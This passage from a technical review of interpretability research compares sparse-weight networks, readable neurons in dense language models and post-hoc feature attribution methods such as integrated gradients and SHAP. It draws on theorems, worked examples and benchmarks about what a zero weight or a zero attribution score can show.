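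This makes it attractive to find sparse connections in a dense model that already exists. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translators, called bridges, that convert each model's activations into the other's at every layer. The training encourages a mixture of dense and sparse layers to make the same predictions as the dense model. In one test, they found the channel for quote type in the sparse model, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both examples were hand-picked and used four-layer models, so they show that the translation can work but not how often it does.

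Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They approximate each dense weight matrix W by the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

This puts a new layer of units between A and B. Each unit takes input from a few channels through A and sends its value to a few outputs through B. The method chooses the weights by minimising the error on a small sample of the model's activations.

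Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. Errors built up across the layers, so they then adjusted the nonzero weights without changing which ones were zero. They compared the result with a model that they trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights:

| Method | Nonzero weights | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
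| Decomposition | 26.8 million | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| Decomposition, then adjustment | 26.8 million | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from the start | 26.8 million | 2,884 million tokens | 3.45 |

The decomposition matched sparse training with less than 1% of the text, though it started from an already trained model. The two methods produced circuits of similar quality on two tasks. On the other two, removing the circuit hurt the decomposed model but barely hurt the sparse-trained model, or even helped it.

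Both models kept about a third of their weights, so the comparison does not show how well decomposition would work if only 1 in 1,000 were kept. Also, only the new units are sparsely connected, and the original neurons can still depend on many inputs. If a neuron receives signals from 30 of the new units, and each of those takes input from 30 channels, there are 900 paths to the neuron, so it could depend on all 768 channels in GPT-2 Small.

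A third approach starts from transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP layer using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, described earlier, penalises the derivatives between features, so its connections can vary with the input. *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* instead learns a fixed list of the earlier features that each feature can depend on.

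On Pythia-70m, many features and connections made sense, but a large share of the features never became active. The method also copied the attention patterns from the original model, so it did not explain them. One feature, for capitalised words after "of", depended on 169 earlier features, most of which responded to "of" in different contexts. A single feature for "of" would have made the list far shorter. The number of inputs a unit has therefore depends on how finely the method divides concepts among the earlier features. The author expects clear benefits only when features have fewer than about 20 connections.

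### Readable neurons in dense models

Gao and colleagues designed their method partly to deal with superposition. According to this hypothesis, a dense model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for several unrelated concepts. If the hypothesis is wrong, or superposition is less common than researchers thought, there is less need for sparse weights.

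A network can have readable neurons without any weight sparsity. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model with ordinary dense weights on children's stories, but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at once. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to guess which new texts would activate the neuron. Its guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted the stories equally well, and 50% expected by chance. This method also requires special training.

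Other researchers have found sparse, readable structure in ordinary models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues reported that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. They also found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and using neurons requires no extra training.

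In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons in the dense model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% more have two related jobs, and he couldn't yet explain 2–4%. He argues that apparently unrelated jobs usually grew out of one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how many weak activations he includes and what he counts as one job.

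A month later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of only at what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to a question about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

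Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether such neurons are useful. Neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want to understand models partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations, so it matters which texts a study uses.

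Even if each neuron is readable, a large model may use so many that an explanation of a single prediction is too long to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe. For each token, they kept only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the parts of a model that it had selected for that token, and the loss rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token rose about twentyfold.

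These findings are consistent with the low scores for individual weights in dense models, because a neuron can have one clear function and still have thousands of nonzero incoming weights, none of which means much alone. The case for using sparse weights to learn what a neuron does is now weaker than it was when Gao and colleagues published. But a dense neuron's weights still don't show which inputs it depends on, so finding out requires running the model and measuring.

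## What does this offer that attribution after training does not?

Post-hoc attribution methods are the usual way to measure which inputs a unit depends on. They need no retraining, so penalising weights is worthwhile only if a column of zeros in the weight matrix lets us establish something that attribution scores don't.

### Three ways to score inputs

Gradient saliency scores each input by the size of its partial derivative, also called the input gradient:

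|∂f/∂x_k| at the point x

The derivative norms described earlier combine this quantity over many points.

Integrated gradients compares the case with a baseline b, such as an all-black image. It follows the straight line from b to x and computes

(x_k − b_k) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_k(b + t(x − b)) dt

For most networks, the inputs' scores add up to f(x) − f(b), so the method divides the change in output among the inputs.

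Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to share a team's winnings among its members. Here the inputs are the team. Let v(S) be the average output when only the inputs in the set S have to keep their values in x. With d inputs, the Shapley value of input k is

Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S with k added) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain k, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. In other words, fix the inputs one at a time in a random order, and note how much the average output changes when input k's turn comes. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. SHAP, a popular method from 2017, applies this to machine learning, and its software usually has to approximate the values.

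The average v(S) can be defined in two ways. The conditional version averages over the examples that share the fixed values. The interventional version draws the remaining inputs from the data regardless of the fixed ones, so it can create combinations that never occur. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) explains that the interventional version is more common because conditional distributions are hard to sample from.

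### Three small cases

Each cell gives the result for x₁, then for x₂. Weights are measured by the lengths of the weight matrix's columns, and integrated gradients uses a baseline of (0, 0). In the cancelling network, which always outputs x₁, the inputs are independent and have mean zero. In the middle column of the table, they are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In the last column, x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

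| Method | Cancelling network at (2, 4) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (0.2, 0.2) | f = x₁ at (1, 1), where x₂ always equals x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.41, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Shapley, interventional | 2, 0 | −0.083, −0.083 | 0.5, 0 |
| Shapley, conditional | 2, 0 | −0.083, −0.083 | 0.25, 0.25 |

On the cancelling network, every attribution method correctly gives x₂ zero, although its weights make it look like the more important input. But the computed gradient can be wrong at (2, 0), where two of the four units are exactly at the kink of the ReLU. Software commonly treats the ReLU's slope there as 0, and so computes a gradient of 1 for x₂ when the true gradient is 0. This can happen in practice because black pixels are exactly 0.

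In the middle column, the weights show a dependence that the gradients and integrated gradients miss. The sum inside the ReLU is −0.6, so small changes have no effect and both gradients are zero. But raising either input alone to 1 raises the output to 0.2. Integrated gradients misses this because the unit stays at zero all the way from the baseline to the input, though a baseline of (1, 1) would have given each input −0.5. Both weights are nonzero and the sum is positive somewhere in the box, so the unit depends on both inputs.

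In the last column, the conditional version gives half the credit to x₂, which the function never uses. Fixing x₂ at 1 reveals that x₁ is also 1, so it raises the average output from 0.5 to 1, just as fixing x₁ does. Each input gets the whole increase when it is fixed first and none when it is fixed second, so each averages 0.25. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states the general rule that an input that never changes the output is guaranteed a score of zero only under the interventional version. In the dispute described earlier, Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum (2020) favour this version in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, while SHAP's developers used it only as an approximation. The conditional scores are closer to a measure of how much each input is needed for prediction.

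Choosing the interventional version doesn't make the ranking stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose one good model relies mostly on x₁ and an equally good one mostly on x₂. A single ranking for both models must be wrong about one of them unless it ties the two inputs. Sparse weights don't avoid this, because a list of nonzero weights is faithful to one network and can change with the random seed, as LassoNet's selections did.

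### Zero on every example

Practitioners often average the absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard inputs whose average is small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether that is safe, and proved that it isn't, even when an input's interventional Shapley value is exactly zero on every example. A small case shows how this can happen. Take

f = x₁ · (4x₂ − 1)

and data in which half the examples are (0, 1), a quarter are (1, 0) and a quarter are (−1, 0). The average output is zero. At (1, 0) the output is −1. Fixing x₁ at 1 and drawing x₂ from the data gives −1 half the time and 3 the other half, so the average rises from 0 to 1. If x₂ is fixed first, fixing x₁ lowers the average from 0 to −1. The two changes cancel, and x₁ gets a Shapley value of zero. The same happens at (−1, 0), and at (0, 1) neither change moves the average. Yet going from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) changes only x₁ and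 takes the output from 1 to −1.

The cancellation relies on f(1, 1) = 3, but the point (1, 1) never occurs in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore compute the scores on the extended support, which contains every combination of the values that each input takes in the data. They prove that an input's Shapley value is zero throughout the extended support if and only if the function doesn't depend on that input there. In this example, x₁ has a Shapley value of 2 at (1, 1).

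In practice, one shuffles each column of the data independently before running SHAP. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a small average score then limits how much the input can matter on average, and that this also holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation. This is the closest attribution comes to a column of zeros. But because the score is an average over sampled points, an input with a small score can still have a large effect in a few cases, as with the rare alarm described earlier.

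### A theorem about guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. It covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline.
- **Linear:** if f is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score that its own function would get alone.

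Integrated gradients and interventional SHAP have both. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP, but their proof doesn't cover it.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output responds to input j when it moves by up to δ from its present value. The user sees only the scores and applies some rule, possibly with a random element, to answer "sensitive" or "insensitive". Let the sensitivity of the rule be its lowest chance of being right about any sensitive model, and its specificity be its lowest chance of being right about any insensitive one. The theorem is

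specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip achieves the same. The result also holds for any other pair of behaviours, such as rising and falling.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some possible values of input j outside the range being tested. It also assumes that the set of possible models includes models that follow either behaviour inside that range and continue in straight lines outside it. Large enough ReLU networks meet this second condition.

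The proof constructs two models that receive the same score. Each has one input, evaluated at x = 0, with a tested range from −1 to 1 and a single baseline point at 3. Model A is zero everywhere. Model B equals x up to x = 1, then falls with a slope of −½ until it reaches zero at x = 3. By completeness, the score is f(0) − f(3), which is zero for both models. Any rule based on the score must therefore output "sensitive" with the same probability, h, for both. It is correct for B with probability h and for A with probability 1 − h, and these probabilities add up to 1.

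Adjusting the slope beyond x = 1 can give B any score without changing its behaviour in the tested range. With many inputs, the proof uses models that add up one-input functions, and linearity reduces the problem to the one-input case.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class, but it leaves open whether the scores are informative for the networks that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ten trained networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked how well the scores predicted whether raising the input would increase the output more than lowering it would, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the input.

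SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, which makes sense because both questions concern small changes. No method clearly beat guessing on images. These experiments are stronger evidence against using the scores this way than the theorem alone is.

### Does a zero weight escape the theorem?

Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss users who can read the weights, but their second assumption suggests an answer. Suppose every weight leading out of input j is zero and j has no other path into the network. Every network that fits this description ignores j, which rules out any network that behaves like Model B, so the pair used in the proof can't be constructed. The theorem therefore seems not to apply when a column of weights is known to be zero, though this is an inference from the assumption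 and the paper does not prove it.

Avoiding the theorem's limits depends on the weights, not the scores. Integrated gradients would give input j a zero in a network where training removed it, but it also gives Model B a zero, and someone who sees only the scores can't tell the two cases apart. The theorem's limits are also avoided only for the inputs that training removed. If a network still uses three inputs, it may well be rich enough for the theorem to apply to their scores.

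For those three, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly by running it many times. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, an effect can't be confined to an arbitrarily narrow range of values, so enough random tests will probably find it. They calculate that for ten inputs and a limit of 1, about 20,000 runs would give at least a 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in the inputs can move the output by more than 1%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is practical for a unit with a short list of inputs but impractical for one that depends on 784 pixels.

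### Irrelevant to a single prediction

A separate dispute concerns inputs that the function uses but that seem irrelevant to a particular prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) defines irrelevance using sufficient sets. A set of inputs is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those inputs at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other inputs are. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member would make it insufficient. An input is irrelevant to the prediction if it belongs to no minimal sufficient set.

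This definition of irrelevance is stricter than the local one described earlier. For x₁ AND x₂ at (0, 0), changing x₁ alone has no effect on the output. But x₁ = 0 is enough to guarantee an output of 0, so x₁ is relevant under this definition.

One of their examples has three binary inputs. The output is x₂ if x₁ = 1, and x₃ if x₁ = 0. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0. Fixing x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 guarantees this, and no other minimal set does, so x₃ is irrelevant to the prediction. To compute its Shapley value, assume that all eight combinations are equally likely:

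| Inputs already fixed | Average output | Average after fixing x₃ = 1 | Change | Weight in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| x₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| x₂ | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The total for x₃ is 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8, and the other two inputs get −1/4 and −3/8. x₃ gets credit even though x₁ is 1 in this case, because x₃ matters whenever x₁ is still free to be 0.

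An irrelevant input can even have the largest attribution score. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a function of four inputs that is 1 if and only if x₁ is 0 and exactly one of the others is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0), the only minimal sufficient set consists of x₂, x₃ and x₄, so x₁ is irrelevant. But x₁ has a Shapley value of 0.172, and each of the others has −0.120.

They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary inputs. In 99.7% of them, an irrelevant input got a nonzero score for at least one of the 16 possible cases. In 1.9%, an irrelevant input got the largest score for at least one case. Serious errors are less common when counted by case instead of by function. By their raw counts, an irrelevant input outscored a relevant one in about 10% of cases and outscored every other input in about 0.16%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*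 (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such functions also exist for any larger number of inputs, but does not establish how common they are.

The best defence of Shapley values is that they serve a different purpose, which is to measure how much learning an input's value should change your estimate of the output. In the example with three inputs, the function does depend on x₃. If you don't yet know x₁, learning that x₃ is 1 should raise your estimate from 1/2 to 3/4, and the Shapley value reflects this. Interventional Shapley values still give zero to every input on which the function doesn't depend, so the result doesn't undermine their use for finding what a unit uses overall. It is a problem when explaining a single decision, such as telling a rejected applicant that x₃ was a reason for the rejection.

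Another objection to the critics' argument is that the sign of the score explains the discrepancy. x₃ has a positive score and the output is 0, so the score may only mean that x₃ pushed the other way. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that an irrelevant input plays no role in changing the prediction either. They also found that in 55% of the functions, an irrelevant input had the same sign as a relevant one in some case. A further objection is to the definition of irrelevance. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that the definition mirrors one that logicians have studied since the 1990s, and reports the same mismatch in practical decision trees. This long history shows that the definition is respectable, but not that it captures what users of SHAP want to know.

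The critics have since tried to repair Shapley values. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) modifies the definition to avoid the known failures, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) also keeps Shapley values but redefines them. A correction can keep Shapley's formula and change only v. For example, v(S) can be 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it isn't. Adding x₃ to a set never makes it sufficient, so x₃ now gets zero, while x₁ and x₂ get ½ each. Marques-Silva's July 2026 talk at the KR conference, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, covered correcting Shapley values in theory and in practice.

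Exact Shapley values are rarely available for large models. Where Huang and Marques-Silva could compute them, SHAP's approximations almost never ranked the inputs in the same order as the exact values.

### Which approach finds the right inputs?

An older benchmark compared the two approaches on data with known answers. Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Neural Networks Interpretation Methods Really Are?*, tested 20 methods on five synthetic datasets of 1,000 samples each. In four of these, between two and six inputs determined the answer, and the researchers added random inputs until there were as many as 2,048. In RING, the positive examples form a ring in two dimensions. In XOR, they fill two opposite quarters of a square. The other two combine these patterns, and one of them adds a noisy sum. If p inputs were relevant, the score was the share of them among the method's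 top p, averaged over all the numbers of inputs:

| Method | RING | XOR | RING + XOR | RING + XOR + SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 25.8% | 53.8% | 35.0% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 24.2% | 53.0% | 35.4% | 55.3% |
| Sampled Shapley values | 23.5% | 52.3% | 35.4% | 55.3% |
| LassoNet | 34.8% | 81.8% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| mRMR | 100% | 12.5% | 81.7% | 74.7% |
| Random forest | 100% | 54.5% | 88.8% | 85.3% |
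| TreeSHAP | 100% | 40.2% | 81.7% | 78.3% |

Passemiers and colleagues named TreeSHAP, mRMR and LassoNet as the best methods, and concluded that methods based on neural networks were far from reliable. TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for a random forest, and mRMR is a statistical filter that uses no predictive model. On four of the five datasets, the random forest's own importance scores were at least as good as TreeSHAP's. The fifth had seven causal inputs among many that were only correlated with the answer. TreeSHAP did best on it, but found only 28.6% of the causal inputs.

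The gradient and Shapley methods scored nearly the same, which suggests that the network they were applied to limited their scores. On RING, the neural networks predicted little better than chance once there were more than 32 inputs. A network that has learned nothing useful depends on random inputs, so even a perfect attribution method would identify random inputs as important. The benchmark scores therefore depend on both the network and the attribution method, as Passemiers and colleagues acknowledge.

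LassoNet's lead over the attribution methods shows that removing inputs during training can also help a network learn. On XOR, this helped LassoNet learn the pattern and predict well with up to 512 inputs. Scoring inputs after training can't help a network that has already failed to learn the pattern. Passemiers and colleagues credit LassoNet's use of cross-validation to choose its penalty strength, so some of its lead may come from tuning.

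Attribution does better in newer results on easier data. *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability* (Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci, 2026) used a synthetic dataset with 3,000 samples and 100 inputs, 30 of them informative. Integrated gradients and similar methods ranked 96% to 99% of the informative inputs in their top 30, while a selection layer trained together with the network found all 30. On an XOR problem with 50 inputs, where the plain network was already 99.9% accurate, every method found the two relevant inputs. So when the network learns the problem, training with selection built in is only slightly better at finding the right inputs.

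Suwa and colleagues also tried a compromise between the two approaches. They froze the weights of a trained network and added a layer in front of it that multiplies each input by its own adjustable weight. These weights start at 1, can't go below 0, and have an L1 penalty. Training changes only this layer, so it takes much less computation than retraining the whole network, and the layer can be removed afterwards.

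This post-hoc layer found 90.6% of the informative inputs on the dataset with 100 inputs, fewer than the other methods. Its selections were more stable on a liver-cancer dataset with 22,284 inputs and 48 samples. The top 100 inputs from two training runs had an average Jaccard index of 0.47, compared with 0.26 for integrated gradients and 0.17 for the layer trained with the network. These stable selections could still be wrong, because nobody knows the right inputs for that dataset. Suwa and colleagues report that the layer does worse with more than two classes and isn't suited to images.

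We can also conclude less from a zero in the post-hoc layer than from a column of zeros in the network. The zero makes the combined model independent of that input, but the frozen network behind the layer may still depend on it. If the network computes 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and x₂ always equals x₁, multiplying the inputs by 2 and 0 gives the same predictions as multiplying them by 1 and 1, with the same L1 penalty. The layer could therefore remove x₂ although the original function uses both inputs equally. Like the conditional Shapley values, the layer is better at showing which inputs are needed for prediction than which inputs the function depends on.

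### Absence and importance

A bank that must show that its model ignores an applicant's age has good reason to prefer zero weights. If every weight on age is zero and age has no other path into the model, the model ignores age for every possible applicant, including those unlike anyone in the data. Attribution scores of zero for individual applicants prove this only if they cover every combination of inputs, as the extended-support theorem requires. The bank could also use a verifier, which needs no retraining but may run out of time.

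If the bank wants to know which of the remaining inputs matter most, the weights don't help much, because rescaling a ReLU network can put them in any order of size without changing the output. Attribution measures the size of each input's effect in units of the output, and computing interventional Shapley values requires only running the model. Attribution is therefore the only option when a developer can't retrain a model, or can't afford the far higher cost of training a sparse language model.

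A short list of inputs also makes attribution more reliable. Exact Shapley values require the average output for every subset of the inputs. There are about 10²³⁶ subsets of 784 pixels, but only 32 for a unit with nonzero weights on just five inputs. If those five inputs are binary, they also have 32 possible combinations of values, so a program can list the unit's output for each combination, compute every Shapley value exactly and check it against that list.
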